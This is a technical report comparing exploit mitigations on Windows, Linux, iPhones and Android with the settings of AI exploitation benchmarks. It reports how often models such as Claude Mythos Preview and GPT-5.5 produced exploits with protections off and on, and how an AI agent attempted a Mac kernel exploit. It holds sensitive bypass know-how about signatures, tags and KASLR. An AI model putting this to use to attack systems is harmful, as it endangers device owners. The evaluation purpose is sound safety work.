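The note can also be lost when the linker combines several pieces of code into a program or library. The linker keeps the note only if every piece has one, so a single file of handwritten assembly code without it is enough to remove it. h3xduck found two common system libraries without the note, one for arithmetic on large numbers and the other for decoding MP3 files. Under Fedora's plan, the system would check the program and all its libraries at start-up and silently leave the shadow stack off if any lacked the note.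 Compatibility mode on Windows is much more flexible, because one unmarked library would weaken the protection without removing it from the rest of the process.

When a program loads an unmarked library after starting, the shadow stack is already on, and under Fedora's plan the load fails with an error. A photo viewer, for example, might start normally but fail to open an image in an unusual format because the plugin for that format is unmarked. Fedora would let packagers exempt such a program with a small configuration file, but the program would then have no shadow stack at all.

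Shadow stacks in Fedora 46 will probably not protect web browsers, the programs most exposed to attack. According to the plan, neither Firefox nor Chrome is compatible with shadow stacks on Linux, partly because their JavaScript engines generate code as they run. Fedora intends to build Firefox without the shadow-stack marking until its developers have fixed the incompatibility.

The ENDBR instructions are even further from being useful to ordinary programs. The Linux kernel documentation lists IBT support only for the kernel and shadow stack support only for programs. glibc's *Hardware Capability Tunables* describes a setting that turns IBT on for a program, but the setting can't work without kernel support. Patel's *[PATCH 0/7] Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking* proposed that support in May 2026. Patel was surprised that Linux still lacked it after compilers had been producing ENDBR instructions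 for years.

Glibc's developers have differed on how useful the existing markers will be. H.J. Lu (2025) expected dynamically linked programs to gain IBT automatically from a glibc update once the kernel supported it. Weimer was less confident when he replied in June 2026 to Patel, in *[PATCH v2 0/5] Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking*. He wrote that too many files had been marked compatible without being tested and that some were broken, so the format of the note might have to change. If it does, distributions would need to rebuild their packages, and eight years of CET builds would have given ordinary programs little protection against corrupted function pointers.

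The Linux kernel is ahead of the programs it runs in adopting control-flow checks. Linux 5.18 added IBT for kernel code, and Poimboeuf enabled it for Fedora in *redhat/configs* after it became an upstream default. The kernel has no shadow stack of its own, and the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Security features status update* (2025) reported no new progress on checking its returns. So in both systems, a stock kernel on recent Intel hardware typically checks indirect calls but not returns.

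| What the check covers | New Windows 11 PC | Current Linux distribution, x86 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect calls in programs | CFG, in code compiled for it | No CET check; the markers are inactive |
| Returns in programs | Shadow stack, if the program opts in and the processor supports it | Shadow stack available but off |
| Indirect calls in the kernel | Kernel CFG, fully active with memory integrity on | IBT on Intel processors that have it, on by default upstream |
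| Returns in the kernel | Shadow stack available but off | No shadow stack |

### What the AI tests leave out

ExploitGym and ExploitBench use only Linux targets, so their scores give no direct evidence about CFG or Windows shadow stacks. Their userspace targets probably resemble stock Linux machines in this respect, because neither would normally have an active shadow stack. But a ROP chain that works against a Linux program would fail in a Windows program that had opted in to shadow stacks, at least in its marked modules, and the attacker would need a method that used whole functions or changed only data.

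AI models may be able to do that. The V8 exploit that Wang and colleagues describe already relied on library functions. If the exploit called those functions from their beginning, every return would have matched the shadow stack. CFG might also have allowed the calls if the functions were on its list.

Anthropic's test on Windows Server 2025 is the main exception to the focus on Linux, but it targeted the kernel. Microsoft's page on kernel-mode stack protection applies to that edition, so the target probably lacked the protection unless the researchers had switched it on. Without it, the target would have had the same protection for kernel returns as a stock Windows 11 laptop. The status of kernel CFG is less certain because it depends on whether memory integrity was active inside the virtual machine.

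A test target can also have stronger protections than the deployed default. Enforcing a shadow stack on a Linux target, as Sean Heelan did in an experiment discussed later, makes the model's task harder than it would be against the same program on a stock distribution. The target's protection of return addresses is then closer to that of a Windows program in strict mode.

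## Pointer authentication and memory tagging on phones

Phones run on Arm processors, which lack Intel's CET but have features that do similar jobs. Pointer authentication (PAC) detects a code address that an attacker has changed. Branch target identification (BTI) limits where an indirect jump can land, and memory tagging can stop the faulty memory access that begins an attack. Apple has used PAC by default since 2018 and memory tagging since September 2025. Android phones generally ship with memory tagging off, if their processors support it at all.

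### How a processor signs a pointer

A 64-bit pointer has more bits than an address needs, and PAC stores a signature in the spare top bits. When the hypothetical photo viewer calls a function, the function starts by having the processor sign the return address. The processor computes the signature from the address, a secret key and a context value, which here is the current position of the stack. Before the function returns, the processor computes the signature again and compares it with the stored one. If they match, it removes the signature and uses the address. Otherwise the program aborts. Gallucci's *ARM64e ABI and Pointer Authentication (PAC)* explains that the compiler adds both steps, so most developers don't need to change their code.

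The viewer can't read the key, which is in processor registers reserved for the operating system. An attacker who has read all of the viewer's memory knows its canary but can't sign a new address. They have to guess a signature, get the program to make one, or reuse a pointer the program has already signed.

### Guessing a signature

The signature fills the bits of a 64-bit pointer that the address doesn't use, except for one bit that indicates whether the address belongs to the kernel or to a program. If addresses are n bits long, the signature is 63 − n bits long. Linux, and therefore Android, keeps the top eight bits of a program's pointers free for other uses, such as memory tags, which shortens their signatures to 55 − n bits. A random guess at a b-bit signature is right with probability 2^−b.

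| Address length | Signature, top eight bits kept free | Chance of a correct guess | Signature, top eight bits included | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 bits | 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 24 bits | 1 in 16.8 million |
| 48 bits | 7 bits | 1 in 128 | 15 bits | 1 in 32,768 |
| 52 bits | 3 bits | 1 in 8 | 11 bits | 1 in 2,048 |

An attacker making 300 attempts a second, as assumed earlier, would guess a 7-bit signature in under half a second on average and a 16-bit one in under four minutes. Attacks on the kernel are much slower because a wrong guess normally crashes the phone. If each restart took 30 seconds, 128 guesses would take about an hour and 65,536 about 23 days, and the owner would surely notice the restarts.

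Longer addresses leave less room for the signature but more for ASLR. On Android, moving from 39-bit to 48-bit addresses adds nine random bits to the ASLR setting for libraries and takes nine bits from the signature. Apple's security guide doesn't give the length of iPhone signatures.

### Reusing a signed pointer

Context values make signed pointers harder to reuse. If an attacker copies a signed return address to a different position on the stack, the processor checks it against a different context and the check fails. The address would still pass at its original position, so an attacker may be able to reuse one that an earlier call stored there.

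Apple's *Operating system integrity*, part of its security guide, lists 14 kinds of data that PAC protects, with the key and context for each. In a C++ object, for example, the context for the pointer to the function table combines the pointer's storage address with a hash of the table's name. An attacker can't reuse this pointer in another object, because the storage address would be different.

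Ordinary function pointers have a context of zero, probably because C programs often copy them between memory locations. If the photo viewer were one of Apple's built-in apps, an attacker could replace its signed decoder pointer with another function pointer signed the same way, and the check would pass. The attacker could then call a whole function other than the intended one, as with CFG on Windows. However, the attacker would first have to find a signed pointer to a useful function, whereas CFG accepts any function on its list.

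The keys also limit where a signed pointer can be reused. Apple signs return addresses with a key that differs between processes, so a signed return address from one app doesn't work in another. Apple's processors mix an extra secret into the keys depending on whether the kernel or a program is running, so an attacker who gets an app to sign a pointer can't use that pointer against the kernel.

### Branch target identification

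BTI, Arm's version of the indirect branch tracking described in the previous section, also relies on marker instructions at permitted destinations. Arm's markers can distinguish destinations meant for calls from those meant for jumps, which makes the check slightly stricter than Intel's. But an attacker can still redirect a call to the start of any function with the right marker.

On Linux and Android, one compiler option, `-mbranch-protection=standard`, adds both BTI markers and signed return addresses. It doesn't sign function pointers, so PAC protects much less on these systems than in Apple's software. Android relies on BTI, where present, to restrict indirect calls. Apple's list of operating-system protections doesn't include BTI, but its signed function pointers also restrict indirect calls.

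### Memory tagging step by step

PAC and BTI act after an attacker has corrupted an address, but memory tagging can act earlier, when the program first accesses memory it shouldn't. Apple describes it to developers as a system of locks and keys, in which each 16-byte piece of memory has a tag and each pointer carries a tag in its high bits. Each tag is four bits long, with 16 possible values.

Suppose the photo viewer keeps its caption in a 64-byte buffer on the heap instead of the stack. The memory allocator, which hands out heap memory, gives the buffer's four 16-byte pieces the tag 5 and returns a pointer with the same tag. If the next block of memory has the tag 9, writing a 200-byte caption causes a fault at the 65th byte. When the viewer frees the buffer, the allocator can change the buffer's tag, so later access through the old pointer normally fails too.

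With random tags, a stray pointer's tag matches that of the memory it reaches once in 16 times, and the processor catches the other 15 (about 94%). The detection rate can be higher for simple overflows because an allocator can always give neighbouring blocks different tags. An exploit that needs two independent matches has a 1 in 256 chance of getting both. Retries help the attacker, as they do with ASLR. A single match takes 16 attempts on average, but each failure crashes the program and may leave a crash report.

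Memory tagging misses any overflow that stays inside one block. If the caption were part of a larger structure that also recorded whether the user may delete files, both would have the same tag, and an overflowing caption could overwrite the permission. Tagging the heap also doesn't protect the stack buffer in the original example. The Android Open Source Project's *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) implementation* lists stack tagging as a compiler feature, separate from the allocator that tags the heap.

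The protection's strength also depends on when the processor reports a mismatch. The Android Open Source Project's *Arm Memory Tagging Extension* lists three modes. In synchronous mode, the program stops at the faulty access. Asynchronous mode slows the program less but lets it run briefly before the system reports the error, which gives an exploit time to act. Asymmetric mode checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously.

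### iPhones before and after September 2025

Apple introduced PAC with the A12 chip in 2018, so every iPhone from the XS and XR onwards has it. iOS and Apple's built-in apps use it by default, but developers of other apps have to opt in by building for arm64e, a separate version of Apple's processor format. Two apps on the same iPhone can therefore differ in whether their own code signs its pointers, though both run on the same protected kernel.

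Apple added memory tagging as part of Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which it announced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* says the company's engineers had rejected Arm's original 2019 design as a defence against attackers. They objected to the delay in asynchronous mode and to the lack of checks on untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022, in which an attacker also needs the right tag to reach untagged memory from tagged memory. Apple uses only the synchronous mode.

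MIE relies first on the memory allocators, which place different types of data on separate pages so that a bug involving one type is less likely to give an attacker control over another. A page on iOS is 16 KB, too large to separate small blocks of the same type, so Apple uses tags for those. This reduces the number of checks the processor has to make. Older iPhones have part of the protection because the kernel's allocator arrived with iOS 15 and the one for programs with iOS 17.

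Apple also tries to keep the tags secret. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, then discarding the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work can still affect how long later operations take, and these timing differences may reveal a tag without causing a crash. Apple designed its chips so that tags don't influence this early execution. For a related weakness, Spectre variant 1, Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to make an exploit work more than 95% of the time. But one might be enough if it were related to the bug under attack.

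The tagging covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes. Developers of other apps can turn it on in Xcode, Apple's development tool, but it can break code that treats pointers as plain numbers. Two pointers to the same place may no longer be equal as numbers if their tags differ, so Apple's training session on the feature includes a segment on hashing, comparing and doing arithmetic on pointer values.

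Apple's security guide now lists MIE for the A19, the M5 and later chips, which brings it to recent Macs and the iPhone 18 generation. Apple describes MIE as "always-on", but it covers only the processes Apple has chosen. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026), an article on the Swiss site macprime, cites the security researcher Stefan Esser as saying that the Preview app on the iPhone 18 Pro has MIE only when the owner turns on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. If Esser is right, an app that opens PDFs from strangers runs without memory tagging by default, even on a fully updated iPhone.

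### Android phones

Android's defaults depend much more on the processor and manufacturer. Arm added PAC in version 8.3 of its architecture and BTI in version 8.5, but most Android phones had version 8.2 cores until manufacturers switched to Armv9 in 2022. Most older Android phones therefore have neither.

On newer Android phones, whether the system libraries use PAC and BTI depends on how the manufacturer built them. Google's build system supports both for 64-bit code, and recent high-end phones probably use them in much of the system, but there seems to be no public list by model. An app's own C and C++ libraries use PAC and BTI only if the developer compiled them with that option. A messaging app with an old image library could therefore run on a new phone without signed return addresses in the code that processes pictures from strangers.

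Android has supported memory tagging since version 12, but few phones could use it at first. In November 2023, PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that Google's Pixel 8 and MediaTek's Dimensity 9300 processor supported it, while Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 did not. The Snapdragon was that year's leading processor for non-Google Android phones, so even an expensive new phone might lack the feature.

The Pixel 8 shipped with memory tagging off. Kees Cook's *Enable MTE on Pixel 8* (2023) explained how an owner could turn it on for programs through the developer options, a menu that Android hides from ordinary users. Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* calls this arrangement experimental. A developer can restart the device with tagging on, but an app may still have to request the protection. Android handles these requests differently for apps and native system programs because apps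 start as copies of the Zygote process.

According to Apple's announcement, Google also offers memory tagging to users who opt in to Advanced Protection, its programme for people at high risk. Apple says tagging on Android is less effective even then, because Google has not integrated it as deeply with the operating system. That is a competitor's opinion, but the technical weakness Apple cites, described below, is real. Owners who have never joined the programme or opened the developer options don't have tagging.

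Google's newest phones appear to have lost memory tagging. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that requires tagging, found that the Pixel 11's processor still has basic support but that the firmware disables it. Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) quotes the developers, who think Google removed most of the supporting hardware to save money and that this made tagging too slow. They are guessing about Google's motives. If the firmware does disable tagging, Advanced Protection can't turn it on unless Google changes the firmware.

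The table gives the state of each generation as sold. In the Android rows, "supported" refers to the processor.

| Phones | PAC | Memory tagging |
|---|---|---|
| iPhones with A11 or earlier chips | None | None |
| iPhones with A12 to A18 chips | On in iOS and built-in apps; opt-in for other apps | None |
| iPhone 17, iPhone Air and later | On in iOS and built-in apps; opt-in for other apps | On in the kernel and selected system processes; opt-in for other apps |
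| Most Android phones from before 2022 | None | None |
| Phones with Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | Supported; use depends on the build | None |
| Phones with Dimensity 9300 | Supported; use depends on the build | Supported; the owner can switch it |
| Pixel 8 | Supported; use depends on the build | Off; the owner can turn it on |
| Pixel 11 | Supported; use depends on the build | Disabled in firmware, according to GrapheneOS |

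### Weaknesses that researchers have found

Attackers can sometimes leak the secret instead of guessing it. Apple acknowledges that its first version of PAC had this flaw. The processor ran the signature check early, which created timing differences that could reveal a valid signature. An attacker could then test candidates without causing a crash, so the calculation in the first table no longer applied. Two academic projects from 2024, StickyTags and TikTag, found a similar problem with memory tags on Google's Pixel phones. According to Apple, the leak allowed attackers to bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Apple says it designed its own chips from the start to prevent such a leak.

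Apple's evidence for MIE comes from its own attack specialists, who worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones so that the chains would work on a system with MIE, but couldn't restore any of them, even with newer bugs. The result is more impressive because the team knew the system better than any outsider, but Apple chose the chains and judged the outcome. Apple also concedes that some bugs survive, including overflows within a single block of memory, though it considers them extremely rare.

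In May 2026, eight months after Apple announced MIE, the small security company Calif demonstrated the first public exploit against a kernel with MIE. The attack gave an ordinary local user full control of a Mac with an M5 chip running macOS 26.4.1. Calif found the two bugs it exploited on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit changed only data and never redirected the processor to a forged address, so PAC's signatures on code pointers gave little protection.

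Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout, but Calif credits its human experts with much of the work of bypassing MIE. The team included Dion Blazakis and other specialists, so the six days aren't evidence of what the model could have done alone. Apple fixed the bugs in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published in July.

Calif's *iPhone* (2026) presents demonstrations from the Hexacon conference in Paris on 16 October, including one-click attacks on the messaging app Signal and on Apple's iMessage. The company also showed a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on the phone, for an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1. iTnews's *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that Apple released an iOS update in response to a jailbreak that bypassed MIE. Calif believes that iOS 27.2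 fixed most of the vulnerabilities used in its earlier jailbreak.

On 3 November, Calif demonstrated an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, using a PDF that the victim had to accept over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices. The attack began on a version of iOS before 27.2 and persisted after the phone was updated to 27.2. Rechsteiner notes that it is unclear whether the attack would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2. Apple had not fixed the flaw that let the attack persist because Calif had not yet sent the technical details.

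In March, Apple had said that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. A demonstration by researchers doesn't contradict that, although Esser dismissed such statements as mostly marketing. The two November findings were that Lockdown Mode gave the Preview app stricter protection than the default, but that Calif still got past it.

### An AI agent on Apple hardware

When Calif published its Mac bugs in July, it invited people and AI systems to build their own exploits before it revealed its solution. This challenge is the closest thing to a public AI exploitation test on Apple's protected hardware. Unlike ExploitGym, it has only one pair of bugs and no scoring system. It also targets a Mac's kernel rather than an iPhone's, though the two are closely related.

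*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) presents an AI agent's own account of trying to exploit a kernel. The agent used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and worked for 43 active hours over five days. Suiche gave it general feedback, such as telling it to stop repeating a failing approach, but left the technical decisions to it. The agent learned to change selected values in kernel memory and read some of its contents, but it did not gain full control.

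The protections blocked two routes. The kernel's own code couldn't change the memory that held users' privilege records, and the other most useful pointers had PAC signatures. After that, the main obstacle was finding where the agent's data was in kernel memory. The leak the agent relied on usually returned empty memory because little else was running on the target.

That target was a virtual machine on a Mac with an M5 Max chip, and the account doesn't confirm that memory tagging was active inside it. The attempt is therefore some evidence of how PAC constrains a model, but not of how memory tagging does. It was also a single attempt by one model, which wrote its own progress report.

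### What the benchmarks can't show about phones

None of the public AI benchmarks covered earlier documents a run on Arm hardware with both PAC and memory tagging enforced. ExploitGym ran on x86 processors. ExploitBench and OpenAI's newer Chrome test use Linux targets, so they would lack Apple's versions of these protections even on an Arm server. Irregular's private suite includes mobile phones, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give the phone models or settings.

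An exploit developed on x86 could fail on a phone at several points. In the V8 example that Wang and colleagues describe, the model took control through a forged object on the heap. If the forgery relied on a false pointer to a function table, Apple's signatures on such pointers would probably have stopped it. Android's standard PAC setting would not, because it signs only return addresses. Whether the same exploit works on a phone could therefore depend as much on the phone's maker as on its processor.

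Memory tagging might make a larger difference. OSS-Fuzz found ExploitGym's userspace bugs with sanitizers, which detect many of the same faulty accesses as memory tags. With synchronous tagging, an input that triggers such an error on the heap would often crash the process before the exploit could continue. The agent would then have to use the bug differently or match the tags. Nobody has published the share of ExploitGym's successes that would still work with tagging enabled, and the existing scores aren't enough to calculate it.

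Current models may still be able to help people break into phones. Calif uses AI in its search for bugs, and Rechsteiner relays a report that the team has access to an unreleased "Cyber" model in OpenAI's Astra series. According to a talk by the team, the model can help produce one-click or zero-click attacks within hours. The talk concerns experts working with a model, whereas a benchmark score for a model working alone would measure what it can do without them. Testing that properly would require phones, or virtual machines in which the testers had confirmed that memory tagging was on.

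## Kernel and browser protections

An attacker who gets past the protections described so far controls one program, with that program's permissions. On a desktop PC, an attacker who controls the hypothetical photo viewer can read the user's documents but cannot install a driver or open another user's files. An attacker who controls a browser tab can do much less. To go further, the attacker usually needs another bug, either in the kernel, which enforces the permissions, or in a more privileged program that accepts requests from the first one.

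### One kernel address per boot

Linux gives a program new addresses at every launch, but kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) chooses the kernel's position only once per boot. If any program leaks a kernel address, that address stays useful until the next restart, which on a server may be months away.

The Linux kernel has few possible starting positions. According to LKDDB, a database that reproduces the help texts for Linux's build options, a 64-bit x86 kernel can start between 16 MB and 1 GB into its region, in steps of at least 2 MB. That allows at most 512 positions (1 GB / 2 MB), or 9 bits of entropy, compared with 28 or more for an ordinary program's code. A 32-bit kernel has 8 bits. On 64-bit x86, three other regions of kernel memory move separately, and each has an average of 30,000 possible addresses, or about 15 bits, according to another help text, *Randomize the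 kernel memory sections*. There seems to be no official figure for Windows.

Guessing is still slow, because a wrong guess normally crashes the machine. If the position changes with each restart, an attacker would need 512 guesses on average, which would take more than four hours at the 30 seconds per restart assumed earlier. A remote attacker who can't find a leaked address would probably give up.

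An attacker already running code on the machine can find the kernel's addresses without guessing or crashing anything, by timing how the processor handles different addresses. Kim, Jang and Shin (2025) used this method to locate the kernel in about 2.5 milliseconds on a server running Ubuntu 24.04 (*Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation*).

*Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025), from Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, describes a different weakness in phones. The Linux kernel's addresses include a second view of all physical memory, called the linear map. This is one of the three regions that Linux randomises separately on 64-bit x86, but Linux no longer randomises it on 64-bit Arm. The kernel's developers stopped because they wanted to leave room for memory added while the system runs, and Android's 39-bit addresses leave little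 spare room.

On Google's Pixel phones, the kernel also occupies the same physical memory after every boot, so its variables have a predictable second address even with KASLR on. Kernel code can't run from this second address, so the weakness doesn't help with code-reuse attacks, but many kernel attacks only need to change data. Samsung's Galaxy S25 and many other phones randomise the physical position, which removes part of the problem. When Project Zero reported both issues, the Linux and Pixel teams replied that this was intended behaviour.

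Project Zero concludes that nobody should rely on KASLR against local attackers, but that it still matters against remote ones. All of ExploitGym's kernel tasks are local, because the agent's code already runs inside the target machine. Turning KASLR off in those tasks saves the agent a step that a skilled local attacker could often complete anyway. Turning it off in a test of remote kernel attacks would remove a much larger obstacle.

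### User namespaces

Linux reserves many kernel functions, such as mounting filesystems or setting up networks, for the administrator, root. A user namespace is a closed-off environment in which an ordinary user counts as root. Users gain no power over the rest of the system, but they can call kernel code that is otherwise off limits to them. A bug in that code could give them real root access.

In its kernel tasks, ExploitGym puts the secret on a storage device that root inside a namespace can't open, so the agent has to gain privileges outside the namespace.

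Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, cites a 2023 Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed unprivileged user namespaces. But removing the feature would break a lot of software, because container tools, the Flatpak package system and several desktop environments use it, often for security. Chrome on Linux also uses it to confine the processes that handle web pages.

Ubuntu is the main desktop distribution that restricts unprivileged user namespaces by default. It introduced the restriction in release 23.10 and made it a default in 24.04. AppArmor, a Linux system that limits what individual programs may do, enforces the rule, and only programs with a legitimate need get a profile that allows namespaces. Before the change, Garcia warned in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that various programs, including some from outside Ubuntu's archive, would stop working.

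Researchers at the security company Qualys found three ways around the rule and reported them to Ubuntu in January 2025. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* says that these bypasses give an attacker no more than most distributions allow every user by default. That is true, but an attacker with an ordinary shell may therefore find Ubuntu little harder to attack than those distributions. The rule works better against an attacker who has taken over a service that AppArmor already confines. Running LXD, Canonical's own container manager, turns the rule off for the whole machine.

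Debian has allowed unprivileged user namespaces by default since version 11, and Fedora allows them too. Debian's and Ubuntu's kernels also have an older switch that disables them for everyone, but Ubuntu regards it as an emergency measure because using it breaks so many programs. Most Android phones appear to ship with kernels built without user namespaces, so their apps can't create them.

ExploitGym uses the older switch. According to an advisory published by Openwall (2025), this switch still permits namespaces on Ubuntu 24.04, where the AppArmor rule does the blocking. ExploitGym's unprotected setting therefore differs from Ubuntu's default, although checking only the switch would suggest a match. It does match the defaults of Debian and Fedora. ExploitGym's protected setting blocks namespaces completely, which is stricter than the defaults of all three distributions.

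### Memory integrity on Windows

Windows has no close equivalent of user namespaces, and its most important recent kernel default applies later in an attack, when an attacker has found a kernel bug and can write to the kernel's memory. Without that default, the attacker could try to add their own code, since the kernel itself controls which of its pages can run as code.

Memory integrity moves that decision out of the kernel. The hypervisor, which runs beneath the kernel, maintains an isolated environment that the kernel can't modify. According to Microsoft, a page of kernel memory becomes executable only after a check inside that environment, and an executable page is never writable. An attacker therefore can't inject code or load an unapproved driver, but can still change data, including the records of each process's privileges, which may be enough for the attack.

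According to a May 2026 version of Microsoft's documentation, Windows 11 turns on memory integrity by default after a clean installation if the PC has a suitable processor, compatible drivers, virtualisation switched on in the firmware, a solid-state drive of at least 64 GB and, on x86, at least 8 GB of memory. Microsoft's Secured-core PCs also have it on. PCs upgraded from Windows 10 didn't get it automatically, so two identical laptops with the same version of Windows could have different settings. The automatic rule also left out Intel's 11th-generation desktop processors, although Microsoft recommends them for the feature.

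Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* (2026) announced that ordinary Windows updates would begin turning memory integrity on for more eligible PCs in October 2026, unless the owner or an administrator had explicitly disabled it. On 11 November, Huculak's *Windows 11 is automatically enabling Memory Integrity* (2026) described the change as under way and explained how to turn the feature off if it causes compatibility or performance problems. The rollout is gradual, so in December 2026 an upgraded PC may or may not have the protection. The Windows Security app shows whether it is on.

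Anthropic's Windows test used a Windows Server 2025 virtual machine. Memory integrity is available on server editions, but Microsoft doesn't list them among the systems that turn it on by default. The target therefore probably lacked this protection, which a new Windows 11 laptop has, unless the researchers turned it on.

### The V8 heap sandbox

Browsers are unusually exposed because any web page can give them a program to run. An attacker's JavaScript runs in the victim's browser, where it can check the results of one step before trying the next. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024), the V8 developers' introduction to the feature, reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, the process that handles a web page. Of those bugs, 60% were in V8.

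Most of these bugs are logic errors, against which the usual remedies work poorly. For example, V8's compiler might treat an array as unable to shrink during a loop and omit a length check, even though a script can shrink it. Rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language such as Rust wouldn't prevent this, because the faulty access happens in the machine code it produces. Memory tagging wouldn't help much either, because V8's compressed pointers leave no room for tags and a script may be able to discover tags by timing the processor.

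V8's developers therefore assume that an attacker will corrupt the JavaScript heap, and try to keep the damage there. Some JavaScript objects give a script access to a block of raw data. Without the sandbox, such an object contains an ordinary 64-bit pointer to the block. An attacker who overwrites the pointer can make the object read and write anywhere in the process's memory.

With the sandbox on, V8 reserves one terabyte (2^40 bytes) of address space and stores a memory block's location as a 40-bit offset from the start of that region instead of as a pointer. Any offset an attacker writes therefore still falls inside the region. V8 also limits block sizes, since a huge size could otherwise let an access run past the region's end.

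When an object has to refer to data outside the region, V8 stores an index into a table of pointers. The table is also outside the region, so an attacker can change the index but can't write a new address into the table. *V8 Sandbox* (saelo, 2022) describes the table in detail. Operating systems treat open files similarly. A program refers to each file by a small number, and only the kernel can map that number to the file.

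To escape the V8 sandbox, an attacker needs a second bug, typically in code that trusts a value from inside the sandbox. V8's developers say that most such bugs found so far were simple, such as a missing length check, and that existing techniques can catch them. They say the sandbox slows V8 by about 1% or less.

The V8 sandbox is meant to stop an attacker from writing to memory outside it. According to V8's readme as of August 2026, the developers assume that an attacker can change anything inside the sandbox and can also read memory outside it, perhaps by timing the processor. ASLR therefore remains a separate protection, and a leaked address doesn't count as a sandbox failure.

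By April 2024, according to V8's developers, the heap sandbox had been on by default in 64-bit Chrome for roughly two years on Windows, Android, macOS, Linux and ChromeOS. Wang and colleagues instead give 2024 as the year it became a default. That spring, Google began paying rewards for ways out of the sandbox, and the developers described Chrome 123 as a sort of "beta" release of it.

The readme still lists the sandbox as on by default wherever V8 supports it, which excludes 32-bit systems. The sandbox is a build option, so a Chrome user can't turn it off in the settings.

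### The renderer's process sandbox

An attacker who escapes the heap sandbox and runs code in the renderer still faces a barrier that doesn't depend on V8. Chrome divides its work between a main browser process, which has the user's permissions, and renderers, which have very few. A renderer must send requests for files or network connections to the browser process, which checks them.

The operating system enforces this division. On Windows, Chrome starts each renderer with almost no rights and blocks its access to the part of the kernel that draws windows. On Android, each renderer is an isolated process with its own user ID and none of Chrome's permissions. A filter also limits which kernel functions the renderer can call.

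An attacker in a renderer can still read whatever the page contains, such as the messages in an open webmail account, and act on that site as the user. On desktops, Chrome normally puts different websites in different processes, so the attacker doesn't automatically get access to the user's bank account as well. On phones, Chrome does this for fewer sites to save memory.

To reach the user's files, the attacker needs a bug in the browser process or in the kernel. A kernel bug is more valuable because it can take the attacker from a web page to control of the whole machine in one step. Chrome restricts the renderer partly to minimize the kernel code it can reach.

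### From the engine shell to a Chrome user

The V8 exploit that Wang and colleagues describe in detail runs in ExploitGym's engine shell and ends by starting a small helper program, which runs as root and reads out the secret. Code in a Chrome renderer normally can't start other programs, so this last step would fail there even if every earlier one worked.

The table lists the barriers in the order an attacker with a V8 bug would meet them. The shell is the version with ASLR and the heap sandbox off, and Chrome is the current 64-bit stable release with default settings.

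| Barrier | Bare engine shell | Chrome on Windows 11 | Chrome on Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 heap sandbox | Off | On | On |
| ASLR | Off | On; about 19 bits for libraries, fixed until the next boot | On; typically 24 bits for libraries, but apps probably share the layout |
| Checks on calls and returns | Not stated | Control Flow Guard in code built with it; no shadow stack in renderers as of 2021 | Pointer authentication and branch targets, if the phone and the build use them |
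| Renderer process sandbox | Absent | On | On |
| Limits on the browser process | No browser process | The user's own permissions | Android's separation of apps |
| Kernel protections | Not part of the task | KASLR; memory integrity on most new PCs | KASLR, weaker on Pixels; no user namespaces on most phones |

One V8 bug is enough in the shell, but an attacker targeting Chrome on Windows would typically also need a way out of the heap sandbox and a third bug to leave the renderer. They may have to leak an address as well, though a good V8 bug sometimes provides one. After taking over the browser process, they could read the user's documents and saved passwords.

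On Android, the same three bugs would give the attacker only what the Chrome app can reach. Android runs each app under a separate user ID, so reading the messages in another app would require a further bug. An attacker who escaped the renderer by exploiting the kernel could bypass this separation on Android and exceed the user's own permissions on Windows.

The shell is also harder to exploit than Chrome in one respect. ExploitGym's agent has to use the bug it is given, while a real attacker can look for a bug in any feature Chrome exposes to web pages, such as graphics, audio or fonts. That choice makes it easier to get into Chrome's renderer, but the attacker still has to escape from the renderer afterward.

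ExploitGym's kernel tasks begin in a process with much more access to the Linux kernel than a Chrome renderer has, so a model that succeeds on both the V8 and kernel tasks may still be unable to attack a Chrome user from start to finish. A kernel exploit that needs user namespaces, as 44% of those in Google's report did, wouldn't work unchanged from a renderer, which normally can't create one. A kernel bug helps a browser attacker only if they can trigger it through the few functions that Chrome's filter leaves open, and ExploitGym doesn't record how many of its 193 kernel bugs meet that condition.

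## How much the missing protections change measured success

Of the tests covered so far, only ExploitGym ran the same models on the same tasks with protections off and then on. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 bugs in the unprotected runs. It succeeded on 45 of those 157 tasks when they were rerun with the protections on.

### ExploitGym before and after

The table gives the number of exploits before and after, with the share that survived in brackets. The last row combines Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1.

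| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 (23%) | 38 → 17 (45%) | 12 → 3 (25%) | 157 → 45 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 (14%) | 27 → 3 (11%) | 22 → 8 (36%) | 120 → 21 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 (5%) | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 (6%) |
| Four weaker models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

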